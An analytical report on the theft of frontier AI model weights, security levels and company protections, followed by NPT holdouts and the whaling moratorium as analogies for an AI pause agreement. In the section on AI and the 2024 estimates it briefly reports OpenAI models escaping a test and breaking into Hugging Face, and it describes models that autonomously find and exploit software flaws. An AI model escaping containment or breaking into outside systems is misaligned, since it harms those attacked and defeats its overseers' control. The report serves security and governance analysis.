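A thief who copies the weights of a closed model gets the model itself, while distillation produces only an imitation. An outsider with enough chips to run it could therefore reach the frontier on the day of the theft. Staying there would be harder, because the weights don't include the methods for building the next model. The leading companies design their security mainly to stop criminals, and none has shown that it could stop a determined state.

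### What the thief gets and still lacks

A thief avoids nearly all of the developer's spending on research and training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for these in 2024, mostly for experiments. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, explains that someone with stolen weights needs only two more things to use the model. These are chips to run it and its architecture, or how its parts fit together, which a thief might be able to work out from the weights.

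RAND cites estimates that training GPT-4 cost $78 million and that generating a thousand tokens with a model costs less than half a cent. For the price of the training run, a thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens, slightly more text than DeepSeek used to train V3.

DeepSeek has published figures for both training and running its models. On one day in February 2025, it served V3 and R1 on an average of about 1,800 H800 chips and generated 168 billion tokens. Each user received a little over 20 tokens per second, so the chips must have been generating about 90,000 answers at any moment.

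| Task | H800 chips |
|---|---|
| Run one copy of V3 | about 16 |
| Write about 90,000 answers at once | about 1,800 |
| Train V3 in 57 days | 2,048 |

A thief who stole a model like DeepSeek-V3 could run a single copy with less than 1 percent of the chips that trained it, but serving a large number of users would take almost as many chips as training did. Today's frontier models are probably larger and need more chips for each answer.

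The thief would also lack much of what the developer learned while building the model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that this know-how is spread across code, documents, experiments and people's memories. That makes it hard to steal all at once but also hard to guard, because a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away an important idea. A state that could steal a company's weights could probably take a lot of its code too.

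Finally, the thief would not get the owner's later fixes and improvements, so the stolen copy would stay the same unless the thief could improve it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that theft could erase years of technological advantage. That is an exaggeration for Moonshot, which is about three months behind, but it may be accurate for a state with no frontier developer.

### Five levels of security

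RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. These include exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords, bribing employees, tampering with suppliers' products and breaking into buildings. The experts judged how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, and RAND then defined a security level (SL) to match each class.

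| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of a required measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Login with more than a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, never on staff computers |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
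| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights kept on a completely isolated network, except copies serving users |

A company has to meet every requirement of a level, because strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, excellent software won't protect the weights if an employee can leave the building with a copy.

The experts largely agreed about security levels SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top two, SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded that SL5 was not possible in 2024 and would probably require help from national security agencies.

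RAND's feasibility scores apply to a single operation, so a thief who tries repeatedly has a higher chance of success than the scores reflect. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts would be 64 percent. A thief could also spread those attempts over several companies, since one frontier model may be enough.

### Where the companies stand

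Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, recommends that the whole industry adopt security at roughly SL4 once AI can either replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons or automate AI research. Anthropic does not promise to reach that level alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had previously committed to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if other companies match them.

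Anthropic does promise to maintain its existing protections, which it calls ASL-3. According to Anthropic's report on them, the security measures protect weights against non-state attackers. In May 2025, Anthropic said the measures also did not cover sophisticated insiders, or employees whom a state had recruited or coerced.

Anthropic's safety roadmap sets a target of July 2027 for most of a list of security improvements, but does not guarantee any specific level of protection against future attackers. Anthropic thinks its AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, so the weights could become much more valuable months before the improvements are complete. In May the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much such networks would slow its work, and it planned to run some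 models in isolated environments soon.

In April, Google introduced a new security standard for models that people could misuse. The standard builds on RAND's SL2 by adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also lets the company judge its security adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. If every company followed that rule, they could all meet it without being secure. Google acknowledges that some measures protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt them.

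OpenAI tightened its security while developing Astra, which is better at hacking than its other models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated testing environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the weights. The list does not specify which attackers these measures would stop. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its main safety document.

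The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that security varied across the industry and might not stop sophisticated attackers. Some developers had made no public commitments about security. SL5, the highest security level, is still years away. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which frontier companies and government partners helped develop, companies that want the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029 must already be working on facilities and hardware. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) reports that by August the US standards agency, NIST, had published only a first draft of its own advice on AI data centers.

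### Known leaks and thefts

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025, and no case seems to have become public since. Weights have leaked, however. In March 2023 somebody posted Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 a Mistral model that performed nearly as well as GPT-4 appeared online, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Apparently neither leak involved breaking into the developer's systems.

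Thieves have taken AI secrets besides weights. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data centers. Those documents contained the kind of know-how that weights don't include.

The lack of confirmed weight thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew about had never become public. A state that had stolen a frontier model would have a strong reason to keep quiet, since the owner might otherwise improve its defenses. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a legal framework that would classify the theft of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. Members of an agreement would need reports of such thefts to know who had reached the frontier,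 but a company can report only the thefts it notices.

### What AI does to the 2024 estimates

RAND warned that the feasibility of some attacks could change substantially. It said one of states' main advantages was access to large numbers of flaws that software makers don't know about. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expected AI to give more power to attackers with fewer resources, and it has since begun to.

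OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a July attack in which other OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. A criminal group with a model like these could have something close to the supply of flaws that RAND associated with states. A company at SL3 would then no longer be safe from criminals, even if its defenses had not changed.

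Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them, and the companies with the most valuable weights also have the best models for this. But these companies depend on suppliers that may be slower to fix theirs. In August OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). AI probably changes the estimates for bribery and burglary much less.

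AI models can also look for weaknesses in the cryptography that protects stored files and logins. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes using Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on the HAWK signature scheme and on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affects systems in use.

An attack on the cryptographic algorithms that protect model weights could weaken that protection in ways that depend on the algorithm. Encryption makes a copied file useless without the key, so a flaw in it could expose stored weights or traffic inside a data center. Digital signatures show that a login or a software update is genuine, so a flaw in them could let a thief pose as an employee.

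To protect against unexpected weaknesses, RAND requires several independent layers of defense, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 30 percent chance of getting through each of four independent layers, its chance of getting through all of them is less than 1 percent. But layers that rely on the same algorithm are not independent, because an attacker that could break the algorithm might get through several at once. RAND's estimates for digital attacks are therefore probably too optimistic now, especially for attackers weaker than states.

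### How a pause changes the incentive

While the leaders keep advancing, a stolen model soon falls behind the frontier. Under a pause it stays there. Suppose that an outsider is six months behind the leaders and advances at half their former pace. Its position after a year depends on whether it steals their best model at the start and whether they pause:

| | Leaders continue | Leaders pause |
|---|---|---|
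| No theft | 12 months behind | Level |
| Theft | 6 months behind | 6 months ahead |

The theft moves the outsider forward by six months of the leaders' progress whether or not the leaders pause, but it gives the outsider the lead only if they do. This assumes that the outsider has the chips and know-how to build on what it stole. An outsider with no research program of its own would be a year behind after a year if the leaders continued, but still level with them if they paused.

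This greater value could also attract stronger attackers. SL4 and SL5 differ partly in how badly a state wants the weights, because the same hackers may carry out both routine and top-priority operations. *The Checklist*, a LessWrong essay on preparing for transformative AI, expects the weights of such systems to be among the world's most sought-after resources. It proposes security against all but the most sophisticated state attacks. A commenter objects that weights this valuable would attract exactly those attacks.

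On the other hand, a pause gives the leaders time to improve their security and leaves them with fewer new models to protect. If nobody may build on a company's best unreleased model, the company can cut the number of employees with access to it or store it on an isolated network. These steps are much harder for a model that serves customers over the internet.

Companies would benefit most from strengthening their security before a pause begins. If a thief has a 2 percent chance of success each month, the chance of at least one theft over a two-year pause is 38 percent. If better security halves the monthly chance every six months, the two-year chance falls to 20 percent, but more than half of that risk comes in the first six months.

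How much security the signatories need depends on who joins. Anthropic argues that companies should defend against the strongest attackers who are not part of a credible safety regime, and that the regime's members would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. By that standard, unless China joined, the signatories would have to withstand one of the world's most capable states for as long as the pause lasted. But theft would be a convenient way for a member to cheat, because it doesn't involve a large training run that inspectors might notice. The members would need some way of checking that nobody was using a stolen model before they could safely relax their defenses.

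### One theft, many holders

A thief can copy stolen weights as easily as the owner can. A state that wanted an advantage would probably keep them to itself or share them with a few allies, perhaps in exchange for chips. A criminal group might sell them to several buyers, and an activist might publish them. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a thief could remove a model's safeguards and distribute the unrestricted version widely.

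Each new holder is another possible source of a leak and may protect the weights less carefully than the original owner did. Once the weights were online, they would be as hard to recall as those of an open-weight model.

### Would scarce chips make theft harmless?

Because suppliers can restrict access to chips, many holders of stolen weights could use the model but not compete at the frontier. A group with two or three servers could use it for cyberattacks but could not train a successor or serve a national economy. On this view, theft is a serious misuse problem but would add few competitors at the frontier.

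The strongest objection is that the stolen model could do research. DeepSeek generated about 90,000 answers at once on 1,800 chips. If a frontier model needed a hundred times as many chips per answer, the same number of chips could still run 900 copies. Running around the clock, they would work as many hours as about 3,800 people on 40-hour weeks, more than the technical staff Leicht budgeted for an entire frontier project. If the model could replace human researchers, as Anthropic expects may happen soon, the thief could use it to rediscover much of the missing know-how and find algorithms that do more with the same chips.

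But research also takes chips for experiments, and chips that are running copies of the model can't be used for those. A thief with 1,800 chips would therefore advance much more slowly than a leading company with the same model and hundreds of times as many chips. The thief could still overtake the leading companies if they had paused.

Stolen weights would thus be most useful to a state that has chips but lacks researchers. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are the states with frontier ambitions that best fit this description, although much of their computing power would remain under American control. Russia would gain a model it could not build itself but would have few chips to improve it with. China already has researchers and chips, so a theft would save it less time than it would save the others, but it is also best able to turn a stolen model into a lead.

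## What did states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty do to it?

Members of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) have dealt with nuclear-armed outsiders for more than half a century, while no AI agreement has yet had to deal with an outsider that has stolen weights or smuggled chips. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining the NPT. North Korea joined, cheated and then announced that it was leaving. Between them, the four states spread nuclear technology, won an exemption from trade rules and bombed members' nuclear sites, but no member besides North Korea has left the treaty.

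### A treaty with two classes of member

The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. Its text, reproduced in *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. They may keep their weapons but must not pass them on or help others build them. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

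In return, the other members get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. That promise has no deadline, so the treaty requires much less of the nuclear powers than of the other members.

A state that tested its first weapon after the cut-off date can join only by giving up its weapons, as South Africa did before it joined in 1991. Changing the date would require the approval of a majority of all members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member that sits on the IAEA's board.

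The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) needed ratification by only three of the five nuclear powers and forty other states to take effect, whereas the test-ban treaty needs all 44 states it names and still lacks nine. The NPT could therefore start without France and China, which joined only in 1992. France said in 1968 that it would behave as if it were a member. China denounced the treaty and reportedly gave Pakistan a weapon design in the early 1980s.

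The briefing book's count of 191 parties includes North Korea, whose withdrawal remains legally contested. The only states that have never joined are India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan, which became independent in 2011 and has no nuclear program.

Many of the states best able to build a bomb took years to ratify the treaty. South Korea, West Germany and Italy ratified it in 1975, Japan in 1976, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. The first four did so within about two years of India's first nuclear test, so India's development of a bomb outside the treaty evidently did not stop them.

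### Ten by 1970, twenty by 1975

*JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) recounts that in March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy feared there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. By the end of 1975, six states had tested a nuclear weapon, and Israel probably had untested ones. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. *The 2026 Review Conference* (Hanson, 2026) calls the treaty remarkably successful overall.

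Kennedy's numbers are a weak guide to what would have happened without the treaty, because many states that could have built weapons had no strong wish to. *To Limit the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, an American government paper from around the time of China's first test in 1964, counted at least three or four more states that could choose to build weapons and be sure of succeeding, and predicted that the number would grow as the technology spread. But Rostow (1964), in *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation*, argued that each government made its own political and military calculation about whether to build them, and that the United States would have to influence these calculations country by country.

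The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, an American government panel from the same period, was also too pessimistic. It thought other states were unlikely to forgo nuclear weapons indefinitely if the two superpowers continued their arms race. The race continued for another twenty years, but nearly all other states still chose not to acquire nuclear weapons.

### India's test and the suppliers' answer

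India refused to sign because the treaty favored states that had already tested nuclear weapons, including China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962. In May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The idea was respectable at the time. The NPT even promises its members the benefits of such explosions, though it forbids non-nuclear members to build the devices themselves.

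The treaty already required members to insist on inspections when they sold nuclear material or specialized equipment to a non-nuclear state. But the inspections needed to cover only what they sold, and France was not a member. In 1975 seven supplier countries, including France and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on stricter rules. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. For AI, France's participation suggests that a supplier may help enforce restrictions even if it rejects the treaty behind them.

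The group did not adopt its strictest rule until 1992, when its members agreed to sell reactors and fuel to non-nuclear states only if they accepted inspections of all their nuclear facilities. This cut off most nuclear trade with India, Pakistan and Israel, but all three already had weapons or could assemble them quickly.

### Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

Pakistan decided to seek a bomb in early 1972, after losing a war with India, and India's test two years later made the project more urgent. A. Q. Khan, an engineer who had worked for a Dutch company, brought home designs for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and Pakistan bought many of the parts from European firms. The United States cut off aid in 1979 but restored it in 1981, because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. It cut off aid again in 1990, after the Soviet army had left.

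Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, all treaty members at the time. This was probably the most direct damage any outsider did to the NPT, because a holdout had become a supplier that the members' export rules did not bind.

Israel built its nuclear weapons using a reactor that France agreed to supply in 1957, but has never confirmed that it has them. In 1969, President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding that Israel would neither test nor declare its weapons, and the United States would stop pressing it to join the treaty. This made it easier for Israel's neighbors to stay non-nuclear, because there was no public test for them to respond to. Egypt ratified the NPT in 1981, although it knew about Israel's program.

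Israel has also used force against members, bombing an Iraqi reactor in 1981, a secret Syrian one in 2007 and Iranian sites in 2025. In effect, a state outside the treaty, without any authority from its members, was preventing others from getting the weapons it had itself.

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, but in 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. It gave notice of withdrawal in 1993 and suspended the notice a day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving. The treaty's exit clause resembles the test ban's but requires only three months' notice, and North Korea claimed that one more day was enough because of its earlier notice. It tested its first weapon in October 2006. In May 2026 its UN ambassador repeated that the treaty did not bind it under any circumstances, according to Particle.news' *North Korea Tells UN It Is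 Not Bound by Nuclear Non‑Proliferation Treaty*.

### What the four paid and gained

India tested more weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan tested its first later the same month. The United States, Japan and others imposed sanctions on both. Pakistan, which relied heavily on foreign loans, came close to default, while India's economy kept growing at about 6 percent a year. The United States began easing its sanctions within months and lifted most of the rest in September 2001, when it wanted both countries' support after the attacks on New York and Washington.

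The United States then went further with India, which it wanted as a partner against China. In September 2008, it persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from the rule requiring inspection of all nuclear facilities. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors, continue its pause on nuclear testing and tighten its export controls. It can now buy uranium and reactors from abroad while still building weapons.

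| State | Main cost | Main gain | Estimated warheads, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Over thirty years of restricted nuclear trade | A deterrent against China, and the 2008 exemption | 180 |
| Pakistan | Loss of American aid in 1979–81 and for most of the 1990s | A deterrent against India's larger army | 170 |
| Israel | Almost no access to foreign nuclear power technology | A deterrent, with little pressure to give it up | 90 |
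| North Korea | Severe UN sanctions since 2006 | Protection against an invasion | 50 |

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea together have about 4 percent of the world's nuclear warheads. The penalties they faced depended less on what they had built than on how much the United States needed them at the time. North Korea has faced the heaviest penalties. It is the only one of the four that broke the treaty's terms as a member, but its hostility to the United States probably explains more of why it was treated differently.

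Critics of the 2008 exemption argued that it gave India the main benefit of membership without the main obligation. Brazil and South Africa had given up their weapons programs and opened all their facilities to inspectors to trade freely. The exemption also made it harder to object when China agreed to sell Pakistan two more reactors, a sale that most other suppliers thought broke the group's rules. Imported fuel also allowed India to save its own uranium for weapons.

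India had an estimated 60 to 70 warheads in 2008 and Pakistan about 60. Both arsenals have since grown roughly 2.8-fold, although only India had the exemption. Pakistan may have been keeping up with India, so the similar growth doesn't prove that the exemption had no effect, but it gives little support to the idea that imported fuel drove the growth of India's arsenal.

No member left the treaty in response to India's exemption, and few could have hoped to copy India, which waited 34 years and had more than a billion people and a powerful sponsor. The exemption probably damaged the suppliers' rule more than the treaty itself. For an AI agreement, the danger is that large states may see it as a precedent and expect the members to make them an offer if they hold out long enough.

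### Iran and the 2026 conference

Members review the treaty about every five years. The latest conference ended in New York on May 22, 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. Flatoff and Kimball report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president then proposed a purely procedural agreement instead, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

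Israel was not a party to the talks, but it was central to two of the three failures. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction, a plan aimed largely at Israel. The 2022 talks failed over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant. In 2026 diplomats also dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected. Members that rely on a holdout or protect it can thus stop the others from even criticizing it.

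Iran has belonged to the treaty since 1970. Before the war of June 2025, it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its inspection obligations, and Israel began bombing the next day (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The United States joined the attack. Strikes hit nuclear sites again in the war that began on February 28, 2026 (Al-Monitor, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*).

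Since June 2025 inspectors have had no access to Iran's bombed sites and have been unable to verify what happened to the uranium. In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association expects no action from the Council, because Russia and China opposed the decision and can veto any penalty (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

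Iran is still a member of the treaty. In November it told the IAEA that talks on inspections could not go ahead under the threat of attack, but that it was firmly committed to resuming them when conditions allowed (Liechtenstein's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026)). On November 23 Ebrahim Azizi, who heads the Iranian parliament's security committee, said that bills to leave the treaty were ready and that parliament could pass one quickly once the leadership decided (Haqqin.az's *Иран готов экстренно выйти из ДНЯО* (2026)).

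Another member of that committee, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, had explained in September why the leadership might hesitate. According to Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026), he thought that Iran should leave only once it had a weapon, and that even debating withdrawal could do Iran further harm. A state that leaves before its weapon is ready reveals its intentions while it is still vulnerable. That risk discourages withdrawal, but it also encourages cheating, because the safest time to leave is after secretly building the weapon.

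Iran's supporters see it as a treaty member that accepted inspections and was still attacked by two nuclear-armed states, while North Korea left, built a bomb and has not been attacked in this way. Its critics answer that Iran enriched uranium far beyond any civilian need and hid parts of its program. Even governments that accept these criticisms may find the supporters' account persuasive, and that could make staying in the treaty look less safe than it used to.

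### Why most members stayed

Many of the states best able to build nuclear weapons were allied with a state that already had them. The United States promised to defend West Germany, Japan and South Korea, and could threaten to withdraw that protection if they sought their own weapons. South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons program in the early 1970s and gave it up under such pressure.

Inspections helped states that feared a neighbor more than a superpower. Argentina and Brazil, which both had suspicious nuclear programs, set up a joint inspection agency in 1991, several years before either joined the NPT. Each could give up the option of a bomb because it could see that the other had done the same. Supplier controls worked on a third group, states that wanted a bomb but lacked the industry to build one, by making a weapons program slower, more expensive and easier to detect.

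Political scientists disagree about how to rank such causes. Scott Sagan argued in the 1990s that security alone couldn't explain why governments sought or gave up nuclear weapons, because domestic politics and national prestige also influenced them. Etel Solingen found that governments that depended on foreign trade and investment were less likely to pursue weapons than inward-looking ones, since a nuclear program would put their economic plans at risk.

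Nicholas Miller argued that sanctions against nuclear weapons programs work better than they appear to. States that depend heavily on the United States expect sanctions to hurt them, so they don't start a program. The states that do start one have the least to lose, and sanctions against them usually fail. The same reasoning applies to AI agreements, where it would be hard to see when the threat of penalties had kept a state from holding out.

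The treaty's own effect is also hard to isolate because states with no interest in nuclear weapons were the most willing to sign. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this statistically and still found that members were less likely to pursue weapons. Their result depends on how well they measured governments' intentions before they joined.

Finally, a new nuclear arsenal rarely took away a member's security. Pakistan's bomb frightened India, but it posed no danger to Mexico or Norway that a bomb of their own would have reduced. The members with most to fear could usually rely on an ally's weapons to deter the new nuclear state. The treaty could therefore fail in one region and still serve its members everywhere else.

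### Chips and plutonium

Several proposals for AI treaties borrow from the NPT, mainly because AI chips resemble the uranium and plutonium in a bomb. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) draws this comparison. Chips and bomb material are both physical, hard to make and needed in large amounts. Inspectors can count them, and only a few suppliers can provide the equipment to produce them.

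The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and hardly changes. The IAEA has long treated 8 kilograms as enough for one weapon. By contrast, the compute needed for a given AI capability has been falling about sixfold a year. If the plutonium requirement fell that fast, 37 grams would be enough after three years, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller amounts. A thief can also copy model weights without limit, which is impossible with plutonium.

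Commercial profit makes AI harder to restrict as well. Nuclear weapons earn their owners nothing, and a state can have nuclear power without them. Inspectors can also tell the two uses apart by measuring uranium enrichment, which is 4.5 percent in reactor fuel like that at Iran's Bushehr plant, while weapons usually need about 90 percent. A frontier AI model may be both a company's best product and its most dangerous system, and no single measurement separates beneficial models from dangerous ones. An AI agreement that promised outsiders the peaceful benefits in return for restraint would have to specify which models counted as peaceful.

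The NPT also required little of its nuclear-armed members, which kept their arsenals and limited everyone else's. A pause in AI would require the United States and China to give up something immediately. They might find it easier to agree on a treaty that preserved their lead, but India rejected that kind of bargain in 1968, and today's middle powers could reject it for the same reason.

Members of an AI agreement would have less time to react to a withdrawal. North Korea took almost four years after announcing its withdrawal to test a nuclear weapon, even with a program already under way. A state that had 29,000 modern chips when it left an AI agreement could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 100 days.

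Above all, the NPT could last despite its holdouts because their governments wanted to survive, so other states could deter them. Deterrence does not prevent accidents, such as a developer losing control of an AI system. Four states have avoided the NPT's restrictions in its 56 years, and most observers still consider it a success. But if four projects outside an AI agreement each had an independent 10 percent chance of losing control of a system and causing a global catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 34 percent.

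## What did the states that kept whaling do to the moratorium?

Members of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) adopted a ban on commercial whaling in 1982. Norway, Japan and Iceland each found a legal way around it and still hunt whales. Together they now kill about 830 a year, compared with nearly 13,000 for all whaling states around 1981. A state that ignores the ban only adds the whales it kills to the total, whereas an accident at one AI project could undo the restraint of all the others.

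### A ban with a way out

The IWC makes rules for the states that have joined the 1946 whaling convention. Changing the catch limits takes three-quarters of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. On July 23, 1982, members voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set every commercial limit to zero. If two of the 25 had voted no, the ban would have failed. The ban took effect with the 1985/86 season in the Antarctic and in 1986 elsewhere.

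EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect* lists eight members that had whaling industries at the time: Japan, the Soviet Union, Norway, Iceland, South Korea, Peru, Brazil and Spain. All but Spain voted against the ban. The other states that voted for it therefore had little or nothing to give up, and several had joined the IWC only a few years earlier.

The convention also lets a member opt out of a new rule by objecting within 90 days. The rule then doesn't bind that member unless it withdraws the objection. Japan, Norway, the Soviet Union and Peru objected to the moratorium, though Peru soon withdrew its objection. The other three had been taking about 80 percent of the world's catch, so at first the moratorium legally covered only about a fifth of it.

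Catches fell even though some states kept whaling. Most of the numbers below come from International Whaling Commission records. They include whales killed illegally or for research, but not those killed in indigenous peoples' hunts, which the moratorium allows. Each Antarctic season counts toward the year it began.

| State | About 1981 | 1986 | 1991 | 2005 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 5,000 | 2,769 | 288 | 1,243 | 326 (2025) |
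| Soviet Union, later Russia | 3,300 | 3,028 | 0 | 0 | 0 (2022) |
| Norway | 2,000 | 379 | 1 | 639 | 418 (2026) |
| South Korea | 760 | 69 | 0 | 3 | 5 (2022) |
| Iceland | 550 | 116 | 0 | 39 | 85 (2026, to mid-September) |
| Brazil, Peru and Spain | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (2022) |
| Total | 12,800 | 6,361 | 289 | 1,924 | about 830 |

The figures in the first column are approximate. Norway's is an average from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. Japan's is the sum of about 1,700 whales that International Whaling Statistics recorded in the North Pacific and roughly 3,300 from the Antarctic.

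### Norway, Japan and Iceland

Norway stopped commercial whaling after the 1987 season but kept its objection to the moratorium. In 1992 the IWC's scientists suggested that the North Atlantic had enough minke whales to allow some hunting. The members refused to set a quota, according to EBSCO's *Norway Resumes Whaling in Defiance of International Ban*, and Norway started again in 1993. It is still a member of the IWC and sets its own quota. Ekolist.cz's *Norští rybáři ulovili za letošní sezonu 418 plejtváků malých* (2026) reports that the 2026 quota was 1,641 minke whales and that Norwegian whalers caught about a quarter of that.

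Japan withdrew its objection under American pressure and stopped commercial whaling by the spring of 1988. By then it had started whaling under a provision of the convention that allows a member to issue permits to kill whales for research and to sell the meat afterward. Japan's first research hunt, in the Antarctic season of 1987/88, killed 273 whales. In 2005 its research hunts killed 1,243.

Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice. In March 2014 the court ruled, by 12 votes to 4, that Japan's Antarctic permits were not for purposes of scientific research. Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. It then started a new research program there and killed 335 whales in 2015/16, more than the 251 it had killed in the last season before the ruling.

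In September 2018 the IWC rejected a Japanese proposal to allow commercial whaling again, and Japan decided to leave. Its exit took effect on June 30, 2019. Outside the convention it could no longer issue research permits, so it gave up the Antarctic hunt and began commercial whaling in its own waters. Leaving the IWC roughly halved Japan's catch, from 640 whales in 2018 to 307 in 2020.

Japan added fin whales to its targets in 2024. It still sends its catch data to the IWC's scientists and uses their method to calculate its catch limits, according to *Japan’s continued cooperation with the IWC after its withdrawal from the ICRW*, by the Fisheries Agency of Japan.

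Iceland voted against the moratorium but did not object in time, so the ban bound it. It left the IWC in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation, a statement that it did not accept the moratorium. It resumed commercial whaling in 2006. By leaving and rejoining, Iceland in effect gained the exemption it had failed to claim in 1982. Some members protested, and the Dutch Treaty Database records that Mexico refused to regard Iceland as a party to the convention.

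Iceland's government plans to submit a bill in February 2027 that could ban whaling permanently, according to AsiaOne's *Iceland to consider whaling ban, potentially leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026). The country's last active whaling company expects to survive, and its head says that earlier bills all "ended in nothing" (Gronholt-Pedersen, *Iceland's Last Whaling Company Shrugs Off Threat Of Permanent Ban*, 2026). In a recent poll, 41 percent of Icelanders opposed whaling and a third supported it.

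### The American threat

The IWC cannot punish anyone, but the United States had two laws it could use against whaling countries. Under the Pelly Amendment of 1971, the commerce secretary can certify that a country's citizens are undermining a conservation agreement, and the president may then ban fish imports from that country. Congress extended this power to all imports in 1992. Under the Packwood-Magnuson Amendment of 1979, a country certified over whaling also automatically lost at least half of its right to fish in American waters.

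| Year | Country | American action | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Japan, Soviet Union | Certified both, no penalty | Both accepted lower catch limits |
| 1978 | Chile, Peru, South Korea | Certified all three, no penalty | All joined the IWC by mid-1979 |
| 1984 | Japan | Threatened to certify | Japan agreed to end commercial whaling |
| 1985 | Soviet Union | Cut its fishing rights | It stopped commercial whaling in 1987 |
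| 1986 | Norway | Certified, no penalty | It stopped commercial whaling after 1987 |
| 1988 | Japan | Ended its fishing rights | Research whaling continued |
| 1993 | Norway | Certified, no penalty | Whaling continued |
| 2004, 2011, 2014 | Iceland | Certified, diplomatic measures only | Whaling continued |

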